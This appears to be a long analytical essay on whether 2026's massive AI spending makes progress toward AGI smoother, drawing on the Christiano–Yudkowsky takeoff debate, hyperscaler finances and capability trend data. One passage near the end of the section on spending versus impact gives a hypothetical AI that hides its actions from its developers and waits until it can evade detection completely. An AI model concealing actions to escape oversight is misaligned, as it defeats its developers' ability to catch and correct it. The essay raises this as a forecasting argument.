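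AWS could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue without AGI. Its revenue grew 39 percent to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 billion a year. To reach $1 trillion in ten years, it would have to grow about 18 percent a year, less than half its present rate. Getting there in five would require about 40 percent a year, which is much harder for a business of that size but still isn't the explosive growth that people associate with AGI.

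An estimate reported in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) is another sign that customers want more computing power than the companies can supply. It finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. It is less certain that this demand is profitable. Meta says that its AI model Muse takes a great deal of computing power to run, and that it expects cost efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year, which would let Muse make money once its revenue has grown. Google has admitted that it still earns less advertising revenue from AI answers and its Gemini chatbot than from ordinary search links.

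The equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete. Google expects its servers to last six years. If the $540 billion of AI infrastructure bought in 2026 lasted that long on average, it would have to earn about $90 billion a year beyond its running costs to recover its purchase price, before any interest or profit. The true figure is somewhat lower because buildings last longer than servers. But the next year's purchases would add a similar amount, so the companies need AI revenue to keep growing fast.

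A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* argued that the spending is not excessive. If the three largest cloud businesses reach $585 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2027, with a profit margin of 35 percent, three years of profit would cover about $615 billion of investment. But the companies will be spending at least that much every year, and much of the profit will come from equipment they already own. A fairer comparison would set each year's spending against only the extra profit it brings.

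Fear of rivals may matter as much as expected profit. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Suppose that building too many data centres would waste $100 billion, while building too few would cost Google $500 billion of its search business. Google should then build them if it thinks the chance of needing them is more than one in six. A company can therefore invest heavily even if it thinks it probably won't need the data centres.

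Platformonomics takes seriously the threat that chatbots could make Google's search more expensive to run or replace it altogether. So Google is spending partly to protect its existing business, which would make sense even if AI never earned as much as search does now. Since each company reasons the same way, they can all end up building more than they would if they could agree on a limit.

### How much belief in AGI explains

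Fitzgerald counts how often companies mention superintelligence on their earnings calls. In October 2026, neither Amazon nor Google mentioned it. This is weak evidence about what their leaders think, because executives on these calls are trying to reassure shareholders who want ordinary profits. Google DeepMind's Hassabis had said four months earlier that AGI was a few years away.

What the money is spent on is better evidence of its purpose. If most of the spending were for AGI, we would expect most of the new chips to go to the laboratories trying to build it, and Epoch AI's finding suggests that they don't. Analysts who follow the companies also don't seem to expect spending to keep growing rapidly. The forecasts in Vanguard's chart rise to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Analysts who expected AGI before 2030 would be unlikely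 to predict that investment in it would level off after 2027.

Meta's reasons for spending are less clear. Unlike the other three, it has no large cloud business whose customers can pay for its data centres, yet its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants "industry-leading levels of compute". He might believe that AI will soon become far more powerful. He might equally hope to sell more advertising, or dislike depending on other companies' technology.

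Belief in AGI probably matters most for getting investment started. People who took AGI seriously founded and led the laboratories, and they made the models that brought in customers. Amazon and Google could then spend hundreds of billions on data centres for ordinary commercial reasons. If so, a few people who saw AGI coming set off heavy investment, but most of the money came from companies that only needed to see a growing market and the risk of losing it to a rival.

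This would not surprise Christiano, who expected people to invest most of the money in the hope of future profit. He also thought revenue would probably be in the trillions. The claim that people invest in hope of profit assumes less than the claim that they invest because they see AGI coming, and the evidence supports it much better.

### Whether the boom is a bubble

Christiano also predicted that "massive speculative rises in AI company valuations" would pay for research, hardware and new computer clusters. Investors who overpay for AI shares still help to build data centres, so the boom could fit his forecast even if it is a bubble, with prices well above what future profits justify.

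Many professional investors now think companies are spending too much. Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers, managing $461 billion, between 6 and 12 November 2026. The share who said companies were overinvesting exceeded the share who said they were underinvesting by a record 38 percentage points, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*, and 52 percent expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. An AI bubble was the main risk to the world economy for 34 percent of the managers, up from 23 percent a month earlier, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026).

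When the four companies reported record capital spending in their October results, investors cut their combined market value by almost $900 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google, lost 13 percent. The companies kept to their plans anyway, which makes it harder to explain the spending as an attempt to please shareholders. They may believe in AI more than their shareholders do, or fear their rivals more than a fall in the share price.

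Until recently the four companies could ignore outside doubts, because they paid for most of what they built from their own profits. S&P Global calculates that in 2021 the companies in the S&P 500 held cash worth 3.3 times their yearly capital spending, about three times the ratio at the height of the dot-com boom. That reserve has been shrinking since. Epoch AI found that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was growing about 70 percent a year, while cash from their operations was growing 23 percent. It projected that their capital spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026.

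Alphabet and Meta both spent more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, sooner than the trend implied. Epoch AI had projected that Alphabet would reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the middle of that year. Alphabet's result also included a European fine and the cost of stocking chips for sale, so the underlying change was smaller than it looks. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had a combined shortfall of about $45 billion, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion.

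A company can run short of cash and still be profitable. A server that costs $60,000 and lasts six years takes $60,000 of cash at once, but reduces reported profit by only $10,000 a year. All five companies were still profitable when Epoch AI made its projection. S&P Global adds that the rest of the index looks more expensive by historical standards than the hyperscalers do, when share prices are compared with profits. This is evidence against a bubble in the hyperscalers' shares, but it is weaker than it seems because the cost of the newest servers has barely begun to reduce their profits.

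Hyperscalers now need outside money to pay for AI. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than double the previous year's total and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit. Meta keeps some of the debt off its books through a data centre project in Louisiana. It owns 20 percent of the project, has agreed to lease the data centre, and guarantees the other investors' returns if it doesn't renew the lease.

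The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when a supplier helps to pay for its own sales. If Nvidia guarantees a loan that a customer uses to buy its chips, Nvidia counts the sale as revenue now but loses money later if the customer can't repay. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* reports worries that a "Bank of Nvidia" backs many interconnected deals of this kind. Revenue from such deals is poor evidence of demand for AI outside the industry.

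The Bank of England credited AI investment with supporting world growth, and found that falls in AI shares had so far spread little to other markets. It did not call AI a mistake or predict a crash, but it was concerned that the hyperscalers' commitments, which Business Standard puts at more than $4 trillion, could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reported that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures even after the autumn's falls.

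Some investors and analysts are optimistic. Goldman Sachs expected American shares to rise 17 percent over the following year, Morgan Stanley thought the AI boom could make 2027 a good year for taking risks, and only about 3 percent of the fund managers in Bank of America's survey expected a recession. A bubble is also hard to identify while it lasts, because people looking at the same revenue disagree about how long it will grow.

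A disappointing year for AI revenue would help distinguish companies' motives for spending on AI. Companies building for present customers should cut back, and companies matching their rivals' spending should then cut back too. Companies that believed AGI was close would want to keep spending, but they would need large profits from another business or lenders who shared their belief.

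## How early and heavy spending would make progress smoother

Whatever the companies' motives, Christiano's prediction also depends on their money making progress smoother. He argued to Yudkowsky in September 2021 that it does, because making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and more people do that work when the reward is larger. He thought the history of technology strongly supported the first claim, and was slightly less sure of the second.

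Suppose twenty improvements could each make a technology 10 percent better. If hardly anyone works on it, all twenty may be untried, and a rich newcomer who makes them all in a year will improve the technology almost sevenfold. If hundreds of teams are already competing, they may have made eighteen of the twenty, and the same newcomer can improve it by only 21 percent.

Christiano thought AI was becoming crowded in this way. The transformer, the design behind large language models, is one of the field's most celebrated inventions. He estimated that the older design it replaced, with ongoing fixes, would lag behind it by a factor of only about three at predicting text. He thought new ideas increasingly helped about as much as a modest increase in model size.

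He also doesn't think fields are neglected by accident. Few people worked on aeroplanes before the Wright brothers because aeroplanes had to become much better than theirs before they mattered. As they improved, an industry grew up around them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI summarised this view as everyone knowing where the treasure is and knowing that it won't make them rich. If that is typical, a neglected field can produce a big jump, but usually only in something that isn't yet important.

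### AlphaGo

Before DeepMind built AlphaGo, computer Go was a neglected field. A single programmer did most of the work on Zen, one of the best programs. Christiano put progress at about 200 Elo points a year. A player with a 200-point advantage can expect to win about three games in four.

Christiano estimated that the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was only slightly ahead of that trend, but that AlphaGo Zero, two years later, was far ahead of it. AlphaGo Zero was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so DeepMind had made sixteen years of progress at the trend rate in about five years. Christiano first guessed that this was five or six years ahead of schedule, but settled on about ten after going through the ratings and allowing for extra hardware and flaws in the measurements.

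The jump is very large if we count DeepMind's successive versions as one advance. AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, across all the technologies it had examined. But Christiano expects a jump when a large laboratory takes over from lone programmers, and he said a field doesn't need trillions of dollars to avoid such a jump.

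Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, drew a different lesson. ("Foom" is his word for an AI rapidly improving itself to overwhelming power.) AlphaGo Zero was simpler than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two. It learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and was superhuman after three days. Within two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI redesigning itself. A single laboratory had also pulled far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought this was because Google had chips that others could not get, or because only DeepMind knew how to use existing ideas, or both.

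Finding a simple design can take a large, expensive team, so the design's simplicity doesn't show that money mattered little. Robin Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* that one innovation sometimes makes a big difference to a product, but that this is rare and most of the value comes from many small innovations.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano can claim much credit for foreseeing AlphaGo's success. Skilled forecasters had given it a 20 percent chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky hadn't disagreed. Christiano said in 2021 that an earlier research paper had made AlphaGo easy to predict, and Yudkowsky asked whether he had said so on the record at the time. Christiano had already admitted that his account of progress in Go was partly hindsight.

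AlphaGo fits Christiano's claim about neglected fields, but it can't test his claim about crowded ones, because Go was never a crowded field. For the same reason, AI Impacts was cautious about drawing conclusions from AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that played several games. If AlphaZero was a leap in playing many games with one system, it would be evidence for jumps around AGI only if people had already been trying hard to build such a system.

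### How large a jump money can buy

A simple model shows why the starting level of spending matters so much. It is only an illustration. Suppose that every doubling of the resources in a field produces one step of progress. The largest jump that money alone can buy is then:

largest jump in steps = log₂(maximum possible spending ÷ present spending)

Suppose each doubling of spending on a method gives one step of progress. If people spend $1 million a year and suddenly raise that to $1 billion, spending doubles about ten times, which gives about ten steps. If an industry already spends $500 billion a year and goes to $5 trillion, spending doubles only about three times, which gives about three steps, even though the industry has added about 4,500 times as much money.

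Three steps at once could still be a lot. A tenfold rise in research spending within a year would also move Christiano towards Yudkowsky's view. A crowded field is safe from this kind of jump only when its spending is already close to the most anyone could spend.

The formula also doesn't give the size of a step. *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023) discusses a period in which the computation a dollar could buy rose a millionfold while research effort rose 18-fold. That is about twenty doublings of computation per dollar and about four of effort, so each doubling of effort went with nearly five doublings of computation per dollar. Multiplying the research budget by 18 could not have bought all that progress at once, because each generation of chips built on the one before.

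Spending also takes time to produce progress. Christiano said in 2023 that if AI labs bought all the available chips, they could train larger models the following year. The next increase would require the manufacturer TSMC to produce more chips, and the one after that would require new factories, so each increase would take longer than the last. Researchers are also limited in number, and Yudkowsky thinks core research teams often stop benefiting from extra people once they have about fifty.

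These delays matter more to the large industry than to the small project. A project with a new $1 billion budget can rent existing chips and hire people who already have the skills, but if an industry tried to spend another $4.5 trillion, most of what it wanted to buy would not exist yet. So the gap between the two jumps may be even wider than the formula implies.

### Early and late spending

Heavy spending makes progress smoother if it comes early, but can cause a jump if it comes late. Suppose AGI takes twenty steps. Each doubling of spending adds one step, the field has room for ten doublings, and better ideas add one more step every year regardless of spending. The table shows how many steps the field has completed under three patterns of spending.

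| Spending | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Gain in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 2 | 10 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Rises to the maximum in year 1 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 1 |
| Rises to the maximum in year 10 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 11 |

AGI arrives in year 10 in every case. If the money comes at the start, AI makes a big jump in year 1, while it is still weak. If the money comes at the end, AI is still less than halfway to AGI one year before AGI arrives.

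The unspent money in the last row is an overhang, a stock of unused resources that developers can put into a new method at once. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* also describes a hardware overhang, in which so much computing power is available when human-level AI arrives that its developers can immediately run many copies of it, or run it much faster. AI Impacts doubts that people would leave such an easy gain unused, because if adding hardware makes AI much better, developers should already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reach any given level of ability.

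Christiano worried in 2023 about an overhang in agents, systems that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents turned out to be important, a small extra investment could greatly improve AI's overall performance. He called such neglect "dry tinder". He guessed that if work on agents sped AI up by one day now, it would slow AI down by half a day later, because people would already have made the easy improvements. He thought the later slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.9 days.

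On this estimate, smoother progress also means AGI arrives somewhat sooner. Christiano thought the trade could still be worthwhile, because a day of preparation is worth at least twice as much once AI is very powerful. He even thought humanity would have been safer if it had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using many more of that year's worse computers. Further progress would then have been harder, because people would already have used the cheap ways to scale up.

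But not all early spending slows later progress. Christiano thought that only spending on software and on AI itself was likely to do that, and that making more and better chips sped it up. Much of the money in 2026 is going into data centres. Filling them with chips has reduced the overhang of money that might otherwise have arrived in a rush, but it also creates a large stock of chips that a better method could use immediately, which may become a new overhang.

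### Chain reactions

More spending may not make progress smoother if AI's ability to improve itself has a threshold, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. After 10,000 generations, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to fewer than one if each produces 0.999 new ones on average, but grow to about 22 million if each produces 1.001. Even in a crowded field, a single ordinary improvement might cross a gap that small.

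A chain reaction can give some warning, though, if something keeps supplying new neutrons. When each neutron produces 0.5 new ones, every neutron supplied leads to two in total. At 0.9 it leads to ten, and at 0.99 to a hundred. In AI research, people keep supplying improvements. If each improvement leads AI to contribute another half an improvement, research already goes twice as fast as people could manage alone. At 0.9 it goes ten times as fast. This resembles Christiano's view that AI will double the speed of research before it can do without people.

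The warning helps only if it lasts long enough. Yudkowsky granted that an almost critical reactor existed before the first critical one, but said it came one hour earlier. Christiano expects the warning for AI to last years. He guessed that the time an AI system would need to improve itself to overwhelming power halves every year. If so, a system that needs two years comes about thirteen years before one that needs two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system would come first, but not that it would clearly come more than two years earlier.

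*Modelling Continuous Progress* expresses this disagreement in an equation adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

dI/dt = (c + s × f(I) × I) × I

The left side of the equation is how fast AI's capability, I, is growing. On the right, c is the effort people put into improving AI, s is the strength of AI's self-improvement, and f(I) is the fraction of its capability that AI can use to improve itself. This fraction rises from 0 to 1 as AI gets better. If it rises suddenly at AGI, growth follows the old trend until then and explodes afterwards. If it rises gradually, growth speeds up earlier and AGI arrives sooner.

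One version of the model starts from an economy that doubles about every 23 years. If f rises gradually, the next three doublings take nine years, four years and about one year. If f rises suddenly, the economy doubles twice at the old rate and then, without warning, in about a year. The post calls it "irresponsible" to apply the model to the real economy this way, but the example shows how the same forces can produce either man's takeoff.

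Raising c, the human effort, brings the takeoff forward but doesn't make it less steep, which is awkward for Christiano. In this model, more money would make progress smoother only if it made f rise more gradually. That could happen if companies worked hard to use mediocre AI in their research as soon as it helped at all, instead of waiting for AI that could do the research alone.

Even without a sudden jump, AI can improve fast enough for one group to gain a large lead. Suppose a laboratory is three months ahead of its closest rival. If AI's capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is 19 percent more capable than the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is eight times as capable.

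AI that does research would also weaken the argument that a crowded field has little room for more resources. By Shulman's figures, each doubling of computing performance took about 16 percent more research effort than the one before. He argues that if AI did the work, each doubling would also at least double the effective workforce. Research resources could then grow very quickly without more money from investors. AI Impacts is not convinced that this would lead to an explosion, because feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate the world, but it accepts that measurements of this particular loop could change its view.

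### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky thinks evolution has shown that a small change in design can bring a huge gain in ability. Natural selection can add only a few genes at a time, yet the few that separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees eventually led to metallurgy, nuclear physics and spaceflight. He concludes that a similar leap must be possible for AI, whatever evolution was selecting for. More investment can't remove that possibility, and somebody might find such a change before weaker AI has had much effect on the economy.

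Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for being useful, whereas people building an AI with a chimpanzee's mental resources would adjust it until it could do valuable work. AI Impacts makes the same point, and expects such an AI to be like a somewhat worse human. It adds that humans may not be unusually far ahead of their ancestors at short-term survival and social success, which are what evolution was selecting for. Our achievements may also owe more to language, which lets groups build up knowledge, than to better individual brains.

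*Continuing the takeoffs debate* asks whether people will pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. One commenter replies that this matters less than it seems. Even if people searched as blindly as evolution does, they would select AI systems for usefulness, so usefulness should still grow continuously. This argument applies only while people are working on useful general AI.

The two men also disagreed about what had changed in our ancestors' brains. Christiano thought it was mostly size. The link between brain size and intelligence in humans, extended down to a brain as small as a chimpanzee's, predicts an IQ of about 40, which he thought was roughly right. Yudkowsky replied that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, so our ancestors must have had better mental algorithms. Ajeya Cotra pointed out that elephants have fewer connections between their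 brain cells.

If size explains most of the difference, more spending should bring steady gains, because companies can buy size a little at a time. If a better algorithm explains it, one cheap idea could be worth more than years of spending. Yudkowsky said that if language models stopped improving with size and needed even one new kind of design, that would favour his view.

### Parts that are useless until the last one is in place

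AGI might have several parts that achieve little until somebody adds the last one, just as half a word processor is useless. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings into a computer. An emulation that was 99 percent complete would probably have far less than 99 percent of the brain's abilities.

Without such a missing part, the size of the last jump depends on how many breakthroughs remain. If they are equally large, each would cover a quarter of the remaining distance if there are four, or 1 percent if there are a hundred. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has listed four, including common sense and the ability to build up knowledge over time, though each might consist of many smaller ones.

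Even if an AI is as useless as half a word processor until it has all its important parts, early spending can make progress smoother by paying more people to look for what is missing. They will probably find it sooner, while chips are slower and the other parts are worse, so the first complete system will be weaker. This only works if the people looking know roughly what is missing. A company that doesn't realise its AI lacks an important part may spend its whole budget improving the parts it has.

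AI Impacts knows of no important technology that started out at a high level on a measure people cared about. The first aeroplane was forty feet wide, but people didn't care about the width of aeroplanes. If AGI suddenly brought a new ability that transformed the economy, some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, should jump as well. Such jumps seem to be very rare, though AI Impacts admits it may not have looked at broad enough measures.

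### From spending to capability to impact

Progress can be smooth in spending but not in capability, or in capability but not in impact. AI Impacts uses guns to illustrate one way this can happen. Suppose today's guns fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500. Manufacturers will then accept costs up to nearly a hundred times higher to reach that speed. When they succeed, bullet speed may jump, but value for money does not, because the better gun also costs far more.

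Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern. They brought a sudden leap in explosive power for their weight, but no obvious leap in destruction per dollar. But the argument depends on manufacturers knowing about the threshold in advance. If they discover it by accident, they may get the hundredfold gain at the old price.

Steady progress in capability can also have a sudden impact. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 90 percent of the time almost never finishes the job. At 99 percent it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Yudkowsky gave the real example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Its second version was the first one good enough to start replacing other methods. Christiano guessed that this advance was worth little compared with the technologies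 that attract heavy investment.

Differences between jobs and workers should make such thresholds less abrupt. AI Impacts points out that people vary in skill and that AI is better at some tasks than others, so AI will not overtake all workers at once. An employer can use AI for the tasks it does well and leave the rest to people. Across the economy, thousands of small thresholds crossed at different times may look like a smooth curve.

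This averaging doesn't smooth out a threshold in the behaviour of a single powerful system. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants to act against its developers and can hide 95 percent of what it does. It makes no attempt, because it expects them to catch it. A slightly better version that can hide everything acts immediately. More investment might produce both versions sooner, but the developers would still see no small attempt before the large one.

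## Whether AI progress has been smooth as spending rose

Past technologies give a rough idea of how often a threshold, a new idea or a burst of money has made progress jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to chess program ratings. As in its work on AGI, AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend a new record came.

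Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, for 88 such jumps in all. But the earlier data were often too patchy to establish a trend, and only 20 of the 88 jumps clearly departed from one. Fourteen of those 20 were longer than a century. Ten events caused those 14 jumps, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. This is more than the handful AI Impacts had verified when it wrote about AGI. However, the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so a typical technology probably has fewer.

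The size of a jump also depends on the growth people expected. The steamship SS Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships had been growing exponentially, it came about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if all ships followed that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

### Whether jumps were rarer where people tried harder

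AI Impacts did not measure how much effort went into each technology, so its study can't directly test Christiano's claim about crowded fields. The closest evidence is its comparison of product features with product performance. A feature is a desirable quality that isn't the product's main purpose, such as a ship's size, while a performance measure is close to that purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can gin in a day. Eleven of the 16 feature trends had a jump of more than a century's worth of progress, compared with none of the six performance trends.

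This is what we would expect if people work hardest on what they care about most, but it is weak evidence. If every trend had the study's average chance of containing a jump that large, six trends would still all lack one about 5 percent of the time. Some of the feature records also go back centuries or millennia, which gives jumps more time to occur. The count of zero also doesn't seem to include two apparent jumps in early cotton ginning, which AI Impacts thinks may just reflect gaps in its knowledge.

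The stories behind the ten events are more informative. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes several that fit Christiano's view, because few people were competing for the record. The steamship Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to be much use except for frightening people. After the first working transatlantic telegraph cable failed, it took eight years to get a second one working, mostly because the project lacked support.

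Nuclear weapons fit the pattern in which large investment comes late. By the time scientists understood that such weapons were possible, it was already worth building them on a huge scale. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

The first intercontinental missile is harder for Christiano to explain. A missile that coasts most of the way has to fly very fast to cross an ocean, so the first one able to cross the Atlantic was bound to be far faster than aeroplanes, even though two superpowers were spending heavily on rockets. Grace adds that anyone comparing the trends in rocket and aeroplane speeds could have predicted this jump.

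### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the success rate to how long the tasks take people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long people take, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task much sooner.

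| Date | Longest time horizon | Estimated doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 1 hour | 7 months |
| Early 2026 | about 5 hours, then about 12 | about 3.5 months |
| November 2026 | up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks | 3.6 months |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures, with a doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The essay *METR Time Horizons* had already put growth at about tenfold a year in early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, took up a large share of computing budgets. No slowdown had appeared by November.

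The fast rate surprised people who were watching closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called that forecast much too conservative, because a model released less than three months after the previous leader had a horizon of about 12 hours, more than double the leader's. METR had few tasks that long, so its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's 27-hour horizon looks close to her forecast, but METR had changed its tasks by then, so the result doesn't settle whether she was right.

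By AI Impacts' method, this is far from a historic jump, which would have to put progress ten years ahead of trend. At one doubling every seven months, time horizons would have taken about 33 months to grow from one hour to 27. They took 20, so AI reached 27 hours about 13 months early. But ten years is a very high threshold for a field that moves this fast. If time horizons grew tenfold a year, a system that came only three years early would have a time horizon a thousand times longer than expected.

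Progress also varies more across tasks than a single number can show. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can easily reward a model for code that runs or a correct sum, but rewarding good judgment is harder.

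In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI, among other evidence, to argue that the benchmark trends are badly misleading about real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded on their own at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That puts their time horizon on real research at around three hours rather than 27.

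Naam is right about the level, but his claim about the growth rate is less certain. In October the agents succeeded at 35 percent of tasks lasting four to eight hours, better than they did in March on tasks half as long. So at a fixed success rate of around a quarter or a third, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend implies almost a fourfold rise over the same period. Naam finds much slower growth at an 80 percent success rate, so agents may be improving more slowly at real work for anyone who needs reliability.

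### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' results on many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Epoch AI says is above the earlier trend. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year before.

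Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether AI progress has sped up gradually or abruptly. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on four measures of progress, then checked how well each curve predicted the later data. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures, including time horizons and a mathematics index. Two separate straight lines predicted best overall, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the later data nearly as well, so the data don't rule out a gradual acceleration.

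A reader debating Christiano's theory in 2021 had similarly suggested that a new idea usually makes a trend steeper without making it jump, because the first version is only slightly better than what people already have. Christiano answered that this seemed broadly compatible with his view. He said that in important fields, a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, and that people notice and invest in it well before it becomes better.

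A second break may have followed. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic's test scores began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025, which METR attributes mostly to AI's help with research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI, whose scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024. If these had been two successive accelerations of the whole field, the best score should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

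### Pretraining loss

A company first pretrains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of text, then teaches it to chat or solve problems. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece a probability of about 37 percent, and a model with a loss of 0.76 gives it about 47 percent.

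In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This is by far the sharpest break in any of the three measures. By November, the faster decline had put OpenAI between four and five years ahead of its old trend. AI Impacts has recorded similar changes of slope in other technologies. In 1956, for example, the yearly gain in the airspeed record rose about eightfold, from 16 to 129 miles an hour.

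The loss fell unevenly before 2026, which the slow trend line doesn't show. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining, which this measure leaves out. So a user would have seen steady progress even though pretraining, one of its main ingredients, barely improved.

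In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the break. gw thinks OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and when it fixed the problem, it applied the accumulated research all at once and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. This is compatible with OpenAI's own account, in which the company attributes the faster progress mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation.

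If gw is right, this was a small overhang inside one of the field's best-funded companies. Money didn't prevent it, because OpenAI couldn't use the money well until it had solved a technical problem. Overall progress stayed fairly smooth because OpenAI could improve its models in other ways and its rivals kept improving theirs. Some of the break could also be measurement error. The researcher Toby Ord worries about this, and thezvi mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might distort the comparison.

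New abilities can appear suddenly even when loss falls steadily. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to questions its researchers had long thought about began appearing one after another in a single chat thread. OpenAI expects more surprises once the loss reaches about 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Of the three measures, this one gives the best evidence for his view, because someone who predicted the loss perfectly could still have been surprised by what the model could do.

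### Whether "smooth" means anything here

Any claim that AI is improving steadily or speeding up needs a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no such scale exists. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but the scores don't show that she is 50 percent better. Similarly, tests can show which of two AI models is better, but not by how much.

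Lewis thinks the index and the time horizon show essentially the same progress on different scales. The index rises in a fairly straight line, while the time horizon curves sharply upwards. If time horizons measured ability directly, the rise from five hours to 12 in early 2026 would be larger than all previous AI progress. The index is also imperfect, because it relies on an assumption about how ability turns into test scores. People also design new tests to suit the models available at the time, so the 2024 acceleration in both measures may partly reflect test design.

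This weakens any argument from the shape of a curve, but a large jump would be visible on almost any axis. If one company had released a model that solved nearly every problem its rivals' models failed, all three measures would show it. No leading company has pulled that far ahead of the others. OpenAI led for a while after 2024, and Anthropic then caught up.

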